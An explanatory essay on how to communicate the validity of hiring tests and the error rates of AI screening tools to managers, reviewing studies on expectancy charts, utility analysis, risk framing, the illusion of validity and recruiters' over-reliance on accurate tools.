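The binomial effect size display turns a correlation of .30 into success rates of 65% for high scorers and 35% for low scorers. It assumes that half of all applicants score high and half succeed. Where only one applicant in five would do well, both percentages are wrong as forecasts. They are also too far apart for most selection tests, because the formula is exact only when scores and performance each have just two values. If both are normally distributed and an employer splits applicants at the middle score, about 60% of the upper half and 40% of the lower half will perform above average. The display therefore shows a gap of 30 points instead of 20, and a manager may believe that two-thirds of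 high scorers will do well when the right figure is three-fifths.

An expectancy chart divides applicants into bands by score and shows how many in each band do well. *Communicating Criterion-Related Validity Using Expectancy Charts* (Cucina, Berger and Busciglio, 2017) gives the values for a correlation of .30 between score and performance, when "doing well" means being in the top fifth of performers.

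| Test score | Share who become top performers | |
|---|---|---|
| Highest fifth | 33.1% | █████████████████ |
| Second fifth | 23.8% | ████████████ |
| Middle fifth | 19.0% | ██████████ |
| Fourth fifth | 14.8% | ███████ |
| Lowest fifth | 9.6% | █████ |

If the employer treats the score as a forecast of top performance, each bar shows the positive predictive value of a score in that band. The highest scorers are more than three times as likely as the lowest to become top performers, but two-thirds of the highest scorers do not. For a correlation of .50, the value that disappointed the human resources director, the bars range from 4.2% to 43.6%.

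An icon array shows the same information with one symbol for each person. The array below represents the top bar of the chart, with filled circles for people who become top performers.

```
100 people chosen        100 people chosen from
at random                the highest fifth of scorers

●●●●●●●●●●               ●●●●●●●●●●
●●●●●●●●●●               ●●●●●●●●●●
○○○○○○○○○○               ●●●●●●●●●●
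○○○○○○○○○○               ●●●○○○○○○○
○○○○○○○○○○               ○○○○○○○○○○
○○○○○○○○○○               ○○○○○○○○○○
○○○○○○○○○○               ○○○○○○○○○○
○○○○○○○○○○               ○○○○○○○○○○
○○○○○○○○○○               ○○○○○○○○○○
○○○○○○○○○○               ○○○○○○○○○○
```

Like natural frequencies, the chart lets the reader count people instead of converting percentages, and it also shows the failures. But the designer chooses which groups to compare. If the left-hand group had come from the lowest fifth of scorers, it would have had 10 filled circles instead of 20, and the test would have looked much stronger.

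### How a fair chart can mislead

The definition of success matters just as much. Litano and colleagues plot the ACT data as an expectancy chart in which success means an average grade above 3.5, the usual standard for the dean's list. About 70% of students in the top fifth of ACT scores reach it, compared with fewer than 25% in the bottom fifth. Partly because many more students count as successes, this looks far more impressive than 33% against 10%, although the correlation is about the same. A scatter plot of the same data, with one dot per student, looks like a shapeless cloud.

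Chart-makers also disagree about whether to use an employer's own records or a formula. Cucina and colleagues, who worked at US Customs and Border Protection, prefer the formula because small samples give erratic bars. They simulated 10,000 studies of 151 employees each, with a true correlation of .26. In 87.4% of the studies, at least one score band did worse than the band below it. One simulated study matched the true correlation exactly, but its bars, from the lowest score band to the highest, were 16.7%, 9.1%, 26.5%, 20.7% and 23.3%. A manager who saw that chart might decide to hire people with middling scores.

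Zhang prefers real records. He argues that percentages from a formula don't describe what actually happened to employees, and that presenting them as if they did may be disingenuous. The formula also assumes a straight-line relationship, so its bars rise steadily even if performance levels off among high scorers, as it may for some personality tests. Both objections are sound, and which one matters more depends largely on the number of employees. With 150 people, the erratic bars produced by real records are the bigger danger, but with many thousands, the records can reveal a curve that the formula would hide.

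A chart-maker who uses a formula can also correct the correlation before drawing the chart. An employer has performance ratings only for the people it hired, who tend to have similar scores, and supervisors rate inconsistently. Both problems lower the observed correlation. Correcting for them raises the .26 in this example to .54, and the top bar from 31% to 46%. Psychologists disagree about when these corrections are justified. Even a justified correction can surprise a manager, because a chart corrected for inconsistent ratings shows predicted true performance, while the manager sees only the ratings. Cucina and colleagues suggest drawing the corrected and uncorrected bars side by side.

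Specialists can also make mistakes when they simplify. One contributor to the column by Litano and colleagues describes a chart that groups trainees by their predicted marks and shows each group's average mark in a final test, where passing required more than 45. For the group with the lowest predictions, the 95% confidence interval ran from about 40 to 44, and the contributor would tell the client that anyone in that group "has a 95% chance of actual failure". But a confidence interval around an average shows where the group's average probably lies. Individual marks vary more widely, so more than 5% of the group could pass.

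### Clearer displays and higher opinions

A good display might improve what people understand, what they think of the test, and what they decide. Most experiments have measured the first two, usually by asking people to rate themselves.

Zhang recruited 225 American adults online and kept the 172 who passed an attention check. Each read about the ACT's validity in one of five forms: r, r squared, a common-language statement, a binomial display or an expectancy chart. On average, people who saw one of the last three forms rated the information 0.89 standard deviations easier to understand than people who saw r or r squared, and rated the ACT 0.61 standard deviations more useful. Those three forms did about equally well.

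These effects are sizeable, but the second is hard to interpret. The usefulness scale measured whether people thought the ACT was an accurate tool and a strong predictor of grades. All five forms described the same relationship, so the experiment showed that some displays raise people's opinion of a test, but not that the higher opinion was more accurate. A display that exaggerated the relationship might raise their opinion even more.

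Voss and Lake tested eight ways of presenting the finding that structured interviews predict performance better than unstructured ones. The participants were 246 students, 245 working adults who had never interviewed anyone for a job, and 144 people who had. Six of the eight were newer displays, including natural frequencies and tables of expected success rates. Overall, the newer displays had a standardised effect of .20 on how well people felt they understood the information (0 would mean no effect), .16 on how much they liked the statistic and .09 on how useful they thought structured interviews were.

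The effect on usefulness was .20 among students but only .03 among hiring managers. The average ratings below show where the differences came from. The "newer displays" columns are simple averages of the six newer displays.

| | Understanding: r | r squared | Newer displays | Usefulness: r | r squared | Newer displays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 3.52 | 3.29 | 4.00 | 3.52 | 3.47 | 3.85 |
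| Working adults | 4.53 | 3.77 | 4.47 | 4.24 | 3.85 | 4.14 |
| Hiring managers | 4.57 | 3.96 | 4.54 | 4.06 | 3.83 | 4.01 |

When Voss and Lake compared older displays with newer ones, they combined the ratings for the correlation (r) and its square, and r squared lowered the combined rating for the older displays. Working adults and hiring managers who saw plain r gave ratings at least as high as those who saw the newer displays. For these two groups, the experiment is stronger evidence against squaring the correlation than for replacing it with a newer display.

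A clearer display may not change hiring managers' opinions because, as Voss and Lake expected, they rely on their own experience of unstructured interviews, which many interviewers like. But managers may also accept that structured interviews predict better and still find them hard to introduce, or fear that they will get less credit for decisions made by a fixed procedure. These explanations cannot be separated using the experiment's results. The difference between managers and students is also not firmly established. The 144 managers were spread over eight forms, about 18 to a form, and were on average 24 years older than the students.

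People's ratings of their own understanding are also weak evidence that they understand the statistics. Voss and Lake gave participants a short mathematical test and found that how well people thought they had understood was predicted by their self-rated comfort with numbers, but not by their test results.

A doctoral dissertation from Bowling Green State University, *Using Icon Array as a Visual Aid for Communicating Validity Information*, included an objective test of comprehension. People scored higher with an icon array than with a bar graph. They also judged the icon array more useful than the binomial display for explaining the validity of structured interviews. Bar graphs and binomial displays were more useful to people who were good at reading graphs, but the icon array was equally useful regardless of that skill. That makes it the safer choice for a slide that managers will pass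 around without anyone to explain it.

Another way to help is to show a test's validity beside other effects, such as those of medical treatments, so that readers can see whether it is large or small. Childers (2023), in *Frequency and Anchoring Effects on Lay Impressions of Comparison Validity Estimates*, found that people thought less of a hiring test when it was shown with four weaker effects than when the same test was shown with only one. Childers had expected the opposite, and people may have rated the test lower because they had more to take in. Showing all the comparisons at once, instead of one after another, raised people's estimates of how well the test worked.

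None of these four studies recorded whether anyone adopted a test or hired a different person. The nearest evidence is an earlier experiment by Brooks, Dalal and Nolan (2014), in which people were willing to pay more for a programme when they read about its benefits in one of the newer forms. Willingness to pay is closer to a decision than a rating is, but participants in a study like this don't have to defend the purchase or work with the new hires.

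### Putting the benefit in money

If managers don't think in correlations, perhaps they will respond to dollars. Utility analysis, which dates from the 1940s, converts a validity coefficient into a financial gain:

gain = (people hired × years they stay × r × value of one standard deviation of performance × average standardised score of those hired) − (applicants × cost of testing each)

Suppose an employer tests 50 applicants at $100 each and hires the 10 highest scorers, who stay for three years. The top fifth of applicants score about 1.4 standard deviations above average. If one standard deviation of performance is worth $20,000 a year, a test with r = .30 brings in 10 × 3 × 0.30 × $20,000 × 1.4, or $252,000. Subtracting the $5,000 cost of testing leaves $247,000.

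Managers may find a return of about 50 to 1 too good to be true, especially as the $20,000 is usually an estimate and the return rises or falls almost in proportion to it. Latham and Whyte (1994), in *The Futility of Utility Analysis*, presented 143 experienced managers with a proposal to introduce a valid selection procedure. Managers who also received a utility analysis supported the proposal less, even though the analysis showed a substantial net benefit.

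Carson, Henderson and Becker (1998), in *Is utility really futile?*, suspected that managers' support for a proposal had dropped in an earlier study because of how the financial estimates were presented. Their own two studies, with 145 and 186 participants, did not reproduce the drop. Managers found a rewritten version easier to understand, and it had a low-to-moderate positive effect on how acceptable they found the proposal, but acceptability stayed "disappointingly low" whichever version they read. The claim that financial estimates put managers off therefore rests on one study that did not replicate. There is better evidence that even a clear estimate of a large benefit persuades few managers.

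Plausibility may matter more to managers than clarity. König, Bösch and colleagues (2013), in *Human resource managers’ attitudes towards utility analysis*, surveyed 104 managers in German-speaking Switzerland, only nine of whom had ever used the method. Managers who found its results plausible liked it much more, but its perceived complexity made no difference once the researchers took other factors into account. However, the questions about plausibility and liking overlapped, since someone who agrees that utility analysis expresses the value of a programme well will almost inevitably call it a good method. The study also measured only attitudes to the method, not whether managers adopted the tests it supported.

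### "80% correct" or "20% wrong"

A vendor can describe the same tool as right 80% of the time or wrong 20% of the time. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, tested whether the wording changes what people do. Unlike the studies of charts, theirs recorded people's choices, but it used an invented medical task with no recruiters or managers.

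Participants looked at pictures of tissue with dark and light cells and diagnosed a fictitious disease by deciding which colour was more common. An AI system labelled each picture "positive" or "negative". It gave the wrong label for 10 of the 60 pictures, always those with the same narrow majority of one colour. Participants could see the right answer if they looked carefully. They then judged another 25 pictures without the AI.

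In the first experiment, 175 university students used the same AI but received different information about it. The second and third experiments used adults recruited online and replaced the percentage with a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table gives the share of wrong answers on the type of picture the AI got wrong. Figures for the second experiment are averages of two equal-sized groups.

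| Experiment | What participants were told | Wrong answers with the AI on | Wrong answers afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | No figure | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI at any stage | 4% | 6% |

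Vicente and Matute's statistical tests do not establish their conclusion that stressing the risk of error protects people better than stressing accuracy, although the percentages differ in that direction. In the second half of the AI-assisted task, the "20% wrong" group made significantly fewer mistakes than the group given no figure, and the "80% correct" group did not. But when the researchers compared the two wordings directly, the difference was far from significant.

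Earlier research is also divided. Vicente and Matute cite a 2005 experiment in which the wording affected how people used an automated aid, and work by Kim and Song in which it did not. Kim and Song found that people who were given an accuracy figure, in either wording, accepted less of an AI's advice than people who were given none.

In the second experiment, a warning without a number reduced mistakes about as much as the "20% wrong" statement had in the first. This suggests that the statement may work mainly by reminding people to look at the picture, and that the exact rate may matter little. But in the third experiment, the same warning made no significant difference while the AI was on, and people with the AI made about eight times as many mistakes on these pictures as people working alone.

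The warning may have had a more lasting benefit. After the researchers switched off the AI in the third experiment, people who had received no warning still made significantly more mistakes than those who had worked alone throughout, as if they had learned to repeat the AI's errors. People who had received the warning did not differ significantly from those who had worked alone. A recruiter who uses a skewed screening tool for months could carry its bias into decisions made without it, but nobody in these experiments used the AI for more than a few minutes.

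Extra caution did no visible harm in the first experiment, since all three groups did about equally well on the pictures that the AI labelled correctly. A recruiter would probably find it harder to doubt only the wrong recommendations, because a CV does not show who will perform well as clearly as a picture shows which colour is more common. An overall error rate does not show which recommendations are wrong either, which is one reason some tools show a confidence figure for each candidate.

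After the first experiment, the researchers asked the students how often the AI had been wrong, which was 16.7% of the time. Students told "20% wrong" guessed 27% on average, and those told "80% correct" guessed 35%. Students given no figure came closest, at 22%, yet they had followed the most wrong advice. Because they gave their estimates only after finishing, some may have noticed the AI's mistakes too late to act on them.

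## Why confidence in one's own judgement survives the statistics

A person can know an error rate and disregard it even when the errors are their own. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman noticed this during his national service in the Israeli army, where he helped choose candidates for officer training. *Don't Blink! The Hazards of Confidence* (Kahneman, 2011) describes one of the tests. Eight candidates who had never met, wearing no badges of rank, had to carry a long log to a wall about six feet high and get the whole group over it. They had to start again if the log touched the ground or the wall, or if any man touched the wall. Kahneman and a colleague watched who took charge, who lost his temper and who stopped trying once the others had rejected his idea. After several tests like this, they graded each man's leadership and decided who was eligible.

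The assessors seldom doubted their judgement of a candidate. A man who had led his group over the wall looked like someone who would lead soldiers in combat. But every few months they compared their grades with the opinions of commanders at the officer school, and each time their forecasts proved only slightly better than guesses. The news depressed them for a while. Then another batch of candidates arrived, and within minutes the assessors felt they could see each man's character as clearly as before. Kahneman recalls that the feedback made no difference to how they judged new candidates, and very little to their confidence. He named this the illusion of validity because it reminded him of optical illusions, which still fool people who know the truth.

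Kahneman's story is a recollection published decades later, not an experiment. Nobody recorded how confident the assessors felt before and after each feedback session. Their continued grading is weak evidence that they stayed confident, because the army required a grade for every candidate regardless of how the assessors rated their own skill.

An earlier account, Kahneman and Tversky's *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), also makes the army's forecasts look more useful. It put the validity coefficient of the army's Officer Selection Board at about .20 to .40. In that range, the higher-rated of two candidates would turn out to be the better one 56% to 63% of the time. Forecasts like that would benefit an army that selects hundreds of officers, but they don't justify certainty about any one candidate.

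Kahneman and Tversky had the board's officers predict each successful candidate's final grade at the school. The officers knew about the research on the validity of their assessments. With a validity coefficient of .30, a candidate who performs two standard deviations above average before the board should get a forecast only 0.6 standard deviations (0.30 × 2) above average. The forecasts should therefore have about 30% of the spread of the real grades, but in more than 200 cases they had almost the same distribution. The officers predicted the top two grades exactly as often as the school awarded them, though they predicted fewer failures than occurred. However, an officer who was unsure of the individual forecasts might still copy the usual spread of grades to make the set look realistic.

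### How a coherent story produces confidence

Kahneman and Tversky explained this confidence by people's habit of predicting whichever outcome most resembles the evidence, which they called representativeness. The man who takes charge at the wall resembles a good officer, so the assessor predicts that he will be one. The resemblance is just as strong if the test is unreliable or good officers are rare, so neither fact changes the forecast much. Kahneman later described this as answering an easier question. The assessors had to predict how a man would perform in training and combat, but they instead judged how he had behaved for an hour with a log.

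On this account, people feel confident when the evidence fits together, even if each piece is weak. Kahneman and Tversky asked people to predict students' grades from pairs of aptitude tests, and told them that all the tests predicted grades equally well. In one pair the two scores tended to agree, and in the other they were unrelated. People felt surer when the scores came from the pair that tended to agree, although that pair predicts grades less well. If each test has a validity of r, and the correlation between the two tests is c, then

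combined validity = r × √(2 ÷ (1 + c))

Two tests with a validity of .30 each have a combined validity of .42 if they are uncorrelated, but only .32 if they correlate at .80, because the second test then mostly repeats the first. The same overlap can occur when an interviewer reads a candidate's CV beforehand. If the interviewer's opinion then agrees with the CV score, the agreement feels like confirmation, but the opinion may only reflect what the interviewer read in the CV.

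Another of their experiments more closely resembles the situation of a manager who has read a tool's error rate. Participants read short personality sketches of five ninth-grade boys, supposedly written by a counsellor. All five had since become graduate students, and for each one participants ranked nine fields of study by how likely he was to be in them. The researchers told 55 participants that such forecasts were right about 55% of the time, and told another 50 that the figure was about 27%.

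| | Told "55% correct" | Told "27% correct" |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence in their own first choice | 70% | 56% |
| Average correlation between their rankings and the size of each field | .13 | .16 |

The stated accuracy affected participants' confidence but hardly changed their rankings. Those who had just read that such forecasts were right 27% of the time still gave their own first choices a 56% chance of being right. Someone who expects a sketch to be misleading should rely more on how many students each field has, but this group did not. Participants did use field size when ranking fields for Don, a student they knew nothing about. The correlation between their average ranking and field size was .74 in his case.

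These results are old and come mostly from student volunteers. Rahal (2024), in *The Representativeness Heuristic Revisited*, approved a plan to repeat all seven of the 1973 studies with about 800 participants. Peter White, a reviewer, warned that people's reports of their own confidence are prone to response biases. An early draft left out the stated accuracy rates, so the replication may not test the result that matters most here.

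Other research links overconfidence to intuition. According to *Metareasoning*, people who get a puzzle wrong are more overconfident when it has a tempting wrong answer, because they generally don't realise there is another answer.

Self-interest can protect confidence too. Kahneman analysed eight years of results for about 25 wealth advisers at an investment firm, which based their bonuses mainly on each year's performance. If some advisers had more skill than others, the same people should have tended to do well every year. Across all 28 pairs of years, the average correlation between the advisers' rankings was .01. Nobody at the firm seemed to disbelieve Kahneman, and he was sure that the firm carried on as before. One executive said, a little defensively, that he had done very well for the firm. The advisers and executives probably stayed confident partly because their pay and reputations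 were at stake, and not only because they had a coherent story.

### Why "15% false positives" may have little effect

The illusion of validity concerns people's faith in their own impressions. Other theories offer possible explanations for why a known probability has so little influence.

Suppose a manager reads that a vetting tool has "15% false positives", meaning that it flags 15% of honest applicants as likely thieves. That figure should affect how seriously the manager takes a flag on an applicant's file, even though it does not by itself give the chance that the applicant is a thief. A tool that caught just as many thieves but flagged only 1% of honest applicants would raise one-fifteenth as many false alarms for each thief caught. A manager who understood this would take the second tool's flags much more seriously.

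*Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) argues that people both estimate a danger and feel something about it, such as worry or dread. The feeling depends heavily on how vividly they picture the harm. A mental picture of a theft is much the same whether its probability is 5% or 50%, so the feeling changes little. When the feeling and the estimate conflict, people often act on the feeling.

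*Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001) compares outcomes that arouse strong and weak emotions. In one experiment, people said how much they would pay to avoid a possible loss of $20 or a possible electric shock.

| Outcome to avoid | Price at a 1% chance | Price at a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| A brief, painful electric shock | $7 | $10 |

The price of avoiding the $20 loss rose 18-fold, but that of avoiding the shock rose by less than half. Loewenstein and colleagues also describe laboratory studies that measured people's heart rate and skin response as they waited for a possible shock. Arousal increased with the strength of the shock but not with its probability, except that people stayed calmer when they knew the probability was zero.

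The affect heuristic is a closely related idea, and *Risk Perception and Affect* (2006) uses the term for any reliance on such feelings when judging risk. Loewenstein and colleagues say that research on the affect heuristic mostly treats feelings as useful information, whereas their own theory concerns feelings that push people away from what they think is best.

The two ideas lead to different predictions about the manager. If risk as feelings is right, a manager who vividly imagines the applicant stealing will reject the applicant whether the tool's false positive rate is 15% or 1%. If the affect heuristic is right, the manager's reaction to the rate depends largely on whether they like the tool. People tend to think that things they dislike are both riskier and less beneficial, so a 15% rate may seem unacceptable to a manager who dislikes the tool but acceptable given its benefits to one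 who likes it.

The evidence for these theories is mixed. In another of Rottenstreich and Hsee's experiments, 40 people chose between a kiss from a favourite film star and $50. When the chance of getting either was only 1%, 70% chose the kiss, compared with 35% when they were certain to get what they chose. Klein and colleagues, in *Many Labs 2*, repeated the experiment with 7,218 people and found a small difference in the opposite direction, with 47% choosing the kiss at a 1% chance and 51% when it was certain. They did not repeat the shock experiment. *Money does not stink* supports the theory with real outcomes. People paid less attention to probabilities when they risked smelling something unpleasant than when they risked an equivalent loss of money.

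In one experiment, clinicians were more likely to keep a patient in hospital if they read that "20 out of 100 patients" like this one would be violent than if they read that violence was "20% likely". The researchers suggested that counts are easier to picture. *Communicating Violence Risk* reports a follow-up with 226 psychologists, in which counts and vivid descriptions both led to more cautious decisions, but only among those who worked in forensic facilities. Writing a risk in natural frequencies helps people calculate, but it may also make some of them more cautious about the same risk.

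Fuzzy-trace theory, developed by the psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd, holds that people remember both an exact figure and its gist, or rough meaning. They may repeat "15%" correctly, but they tend to base their decisions on the simplest gist that separates their options, such as "some mistakes" or "no mistakes".

The theory offers an explanation for responses to a problem that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981, about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When people chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everyone, 72% chose the certain programme. When the researchers described the same programme as one in which 400 people would die, only 22% chose it. According to the theory, people reduce the first version to its gist, a choice between "some people saved" and "perhaps nobody saved", and so prefer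 the certain programme. They reduce the second to a choice between "some people die" and "perhaps nobody dies", and so prefer the gamble.

Loewenstein and colleagues cite an experiment with a similar pattern. People were willing to pay considerably more to reduce an insect spray's poisoning risk from 5 in 10,000 to zero than from 15 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000, although the second reduction is twice as large. Only the first changes the gist from "some risk" to "no risk". But worry also disappears at zero, so the result fits the risk-as-feelings hypothesis equally well.

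On this theory, the manager is likely to remember the tool as "usually right" or "sometimes wrong", and would treat its flags the same way if the figure were 10%. That could explain why a warning without a number worked about as well as "20% wrong" in Vicente and Matute's experiments. But the theory also suggests that "20% wrong" and "80% correct" should lead to different decisions, because they emphasise different gists, and a direct comparison found no significant difference. Framing effects like the one in the disease problem also persist when both versions state how many people will live and how many will die, so the contrast between "some" and "none" cannot be the whole explanation. The theory can also fit almost any result unless researchers say in advance which gist people will take from a figure.

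**Evaluability.** A third possibility is that the manager doesn't know whether 15% is good or bad. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, used this idea to explain why people's preference between two options sometimes reverses when they see each alone instead of side by side. Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein reviewed many such reversals. When people judge an option alone, they rely on the features that are easy to evaluate, even if other features matter more.

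In an experiment reported by Hsee (1998), people valued a set of 24 intact dishes more highly than a set with the same 24 plus seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones, but only when they saw one set at a time. Someone who sees a single set can't easily tell whether 31 intact pieces is a lot, but can tell that broken dishes are bad. When people saw both sets together, they preferred the larger one.

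The manager would give "15% false positives" little weight compared with things that are easier to judge, such as a gap in the applicant's work history. The figure would matter more if the manager also saw that rival tools had rates of 5% and 30%. If this is right, a vendor or regulator could fix the problem just by printing the comparison.

However, the reversals have a rival explanation. Weaver and Garcia, in *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information*, found that people average the parts of an option when they judge it alone and add them up when they compare it with another. Adding the Railway Credit Union to a CV that lists Goldman Sachs makes the CV look worse on its own but better beside another CV. Broken dishes would lower an average in the same way, even if everyone knew how many dishes to expect. Li and Hsee (2019), in *Beyond preference reversal*, point out that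 when two options differ in two ways, a reversal does not show which difference gained or lost influence. Comparisons also do not always work as intended. Childers found that people thought less of a hiring test when they saw it alongside four weaker effects than alongside one.

### When a manager has good reason to discount the rate

A manager may have good reasons to ignore the error rate, although all these theories assume that doing so is a mistake.

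A manager may object that the tool's 15% rate of flagging honest applicants describes a group and is little guide to any one applicant. This is partly right, because everyone belongs to many groups with different rates. If the tool flags 40% of honest applicants who have worked abroad, the manager should use that figure for someone who has worked abroad. The manager should therefore look for a more relevant rate rather than ignore rates altogether. The manager's own judgement also has an error rate, and a manager who dismisses the tool's rate because it describes a group should dismiss that one for the same reason.

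Institutions routinely apply group rates to individuals. *Current Directions in Violence Risk Assessment* notes that violence risk assessments inform decisions about bail, sentencing, parole and confinement in hospital, and that some American statutes require particular instruments. An employer who rejects the practice in principle would have to reject these uses as well as hiring software, though the fact that the practice is common doesn't prove it is right.

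People also accept group rates for individuals when they know nothing else. Kahneman and Tversky told 85 people that psychologists had written descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another 86 that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Asked about a man picked at random, with no description, the two groups put the chance that he was an engineer at 30% and 70%. Both groups had already read five descriptions, including one of Dick, a married man of high ability whose colleagues liked him. That description gives no clue to his job, so their answers for Dick should also have been 30% and 70%, but both groups said 50%.

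Across all five descriptions, the average answer was 50% in the group told that 30 of the 100 men were engineers and 55% in the group told that 70 were. The difference was statistically significant but much too small. Raising the number of engineers from 30 in 100 to 70 in 100 multiplies the odds that a man is an engineer by (7 ÷ 3) ÷ (3 ÷ 7), or about 5.4, whatever his description says. If a description leads the first group to say 50%, the second group should say 84%. The participants accepted group rates in principle, since they used them for the man without a description, but they largely set the rate aside when they had a description, even a worthless one.

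A manager may also have information that the tool didn't use. Suppose half of the applicants a hiring tool recommends are suitable, so the odds are 1 to 1. A former boss then praises one of them, and such praise is four times as common for suitable people as for unsuitable ones. The odds that the candidate is suitable become 4 to 1, or an 80% chance, and the manager is right to be more confident than the tool's record alone would justify. But if only a fifth of the tool's recommendations were suitable, the same praise would raise the chance only to 50%. Private information can justify a different estimate from the tool's, but the manager's confidence should still depend on the tool's error rate. The information must also be new, because praise for a qualification that the tool has already counted adds nothing.

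Managers can easily overestimate what they know. Kahneman suggests trusting intuition only if the situation is regular enough to be predictable and the person has had enough prompt feedback to learn from. Recruiters may wait months to find out how a new employee performs, and they almost never find out how rejected applicants would have done. An employer can test managers' claims to private knowledge by checking whether their overrides turn out better than the tool's recommendations would have.

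A third good reason is that the manager may answer for only one kind of error. Let B be the harm to the manager from a bad hire and M the harm from missing a good one. Hiring is worthwhile for the manager only if

chance that the applicant is suitable > B ÷ (B + M)

If a manager gets nine times as much blame for a bad hire as for missing a good one, the manager will hire only applicants with at least a 90% chance of being suitable. Applicants with an 80% chance will be rejected along with those with a 50% chance. Replacing a poor tool with a much better one may change none of these decisions, even though the manager fully understands both error rates. Any fault lies in how the employer assigns blame.

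To separate these explanations, a researcher could give managers identical candidate files with different error rates, and record both their confidence and their decisions.

| Explanation | Confidence when the rate changes | Decisions when the rate changes | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager rejects group rates in principle | Stays the same | Stay the same | The manager also ignores the rate for an applicant about whom nothing else is known |
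| The manager has private information | Changes | Change in borderline cases | The manager's overrides turn out better than the tool's recommendations |
| The manager answers for one kind of error | Changes | Change only when the chance crosses the threshold | Decisions change when the penalties change |
| The manager lacks felt understanding | Changes too little | Change too little | The manager uses the rate for an unknown applicant but drops it after reading irrelevant details |

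The answers about Dick fit the last row. So do the results of an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, in which 114 psychology graduate students read a sketch of a student called Tom W., based on projective tests, which infer personality from responses to ambiguous material. The sketch made him sound like a stereotypical computer scientist. The students estimated that predictions based on such tests would be right only 23% of the time. Yet more than 95% of them judged Tom W. more likely to be studying computer science than humanities or education, which other participants estimated had about three times as many students. The students had no private information about him and no reason to fear one mistake more than another, so neither explains why their predictions conflicted with their own opinion of the evidence.

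Nobody had any reason to dread Tom W., so felt understanding can fail without emotion being involved. People may notice a resemblance and consider nothing else. To find out whether emotion matters in vetting, a researcher could keep the file and the error rate the same and change only what the tool predicts. If managers respond to the rate when the tool predicts lateness but not when it predicts violence, emotion is a likely cause of the difference. If they ignore the rate in both cases but respond once they see the rates of rival tools, they probably ignored it because they could not tell whether it was good or bad.

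## Being told a tool's accuracy and seeing its mistakes

A manager who can't tell whether "15% false positives" is a good rate might learn more by watching the tool at work. People usually give a rare event too much weight in their decisions when they read its probability, and too little when they see outcomes one at a time. Psychologists call this difference the description-experience gap.

Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev showed in 2004 that people choose differently between simple gambles when they read the probabilities than when they learn about them by sampling outcomes. In one problem, people chose between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32. Among those who read the probabilities, 64% accepted the certain loss. Others saw only two unlabelled buttons, which they could press as often as they liked to see sample outcomes before choosing.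 Of this group, 28% accepted the certain loss. They typically stopped after about 15 presses across both buttons, so many had seen the large loss once or not at all.

Suppose a tool is wrong in 5% of cases and a recruiter checks 20 of its verdicts. On average one will be wrong, but the chance that all 20 are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. There is a 38% chance of exactly one mistake and a 26% chance of two or more. Three recruiters who each checked 20 verdicts could therefore conclude that the same tool is faultless, fairly good or rather unreliable.

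Twenty correct predictions in a row are also weak evidence that a tool is good. A tool that errs 14% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting 20 cases right in a row. A recruiter would have to check 59 cases to have a 95% chance of meeting at least one mistake from a tool that errs 5% of the time, and would also have to recognise the mistake.

Small samples explain much of the gap, but not all. Dirk Wulff and colleagues pooled more than 70,000 choices in a 2018 meta-analysis and found that the largest cause was that people tend to stop sampling before they have seen every outcome. But a gap remained even when the samples closely matched the true probabilities. The general pattern also has exceptions, since a single striking mistake can put people off a tool altogether.

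### Drawing outcomes one by one

Some researchers have used simulated experience, in which people watch a computer program draw outcomes from known probabilities. The earlier hiring tool recommended 320 applicants, half of whom were suitable. In a simulation of that tool, each press of a button would show one recommended applicant and then reveal whether that person was suitable. After 40 presses, a recruiter would have seen about 20 unsuitable applicants, and might find it harder to treat a recommendation as almost certainly right.

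Robin Hogarth and Emre Soyer tested the method in 2011 by having people watch simulated outcomes for seven well-known probability problems. Even people with no statistical training then gave accurate answers, which is evidence of better statistical understanding, and many preferred the simulation to a written description. Christine Kaufmann, Martin Weber and Emily Haisley came closer to measuring felt understanding in 2013 by asking people to divide money between a risky fund and a safe one. People who had sampled the risky fund's returns put more money into it than people who had read a numerical description. They also felt more confident about the fund and thought a loss less likely.

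So sampling can change people's choices as well as their answers, but bolder choices aren't always better. If a vetting tool rarely misses a dangerous person, an official who samples its results might worry too little about the misses. Letting the official stop sampling at any time would bring back the problem of small samples. The program also needs the right probabilities, which an employer can't supply if it doesn't know what share of its applicants are suitable.

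### Recruiters with a better tool and a worse one

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) describes an experiment in which professional recruiters were told a tool's accuracy rate and given practice on real cases. Dell'Acqua argued that a more accurate tool can lead to worse decisions because recruiters stop checking it.

The argument starts from a simple model. A recruiter gains 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. Studying the application carefully costs C, and the model assumes that it always reveals the right answer, so careful study is worth 1 − C. Accepting the tool's answer costs nothing and is worth the chance that the answer is right. The recruiter therefore studies an application only if

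chance that the tool's answer is wrong > C

Suppose C is 0.20. If the tool's answer has a 25% chance of error, the recruiter studies the application and always decides correctly. If a better tool cuts that chance to 15%, the recruiter accepts the answer and is wrong 15% of the time. The recruiter's average gain rises from 0.80 to 0.85, but the employer gets worse decisions. In the full model, the chance of error varies by candidate, and a more accurate tool leaves fewer candidates in doubt. Decisions are perfect with a useless tool, because the recruiter studies every application, and with a faultless one, but are worse with tools in between.

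This depends heavily on the assumption that effort always leads to the right answer. Dell'Acqua assumed this to keep the mathematics simple, and expected the same tension in a model where effort only makes the right answer more likely. But if even careful study gives the right answer only 72% of the time, a recruiter who relies on it instead of a tool that is right 85% of the time will make more mistakes.

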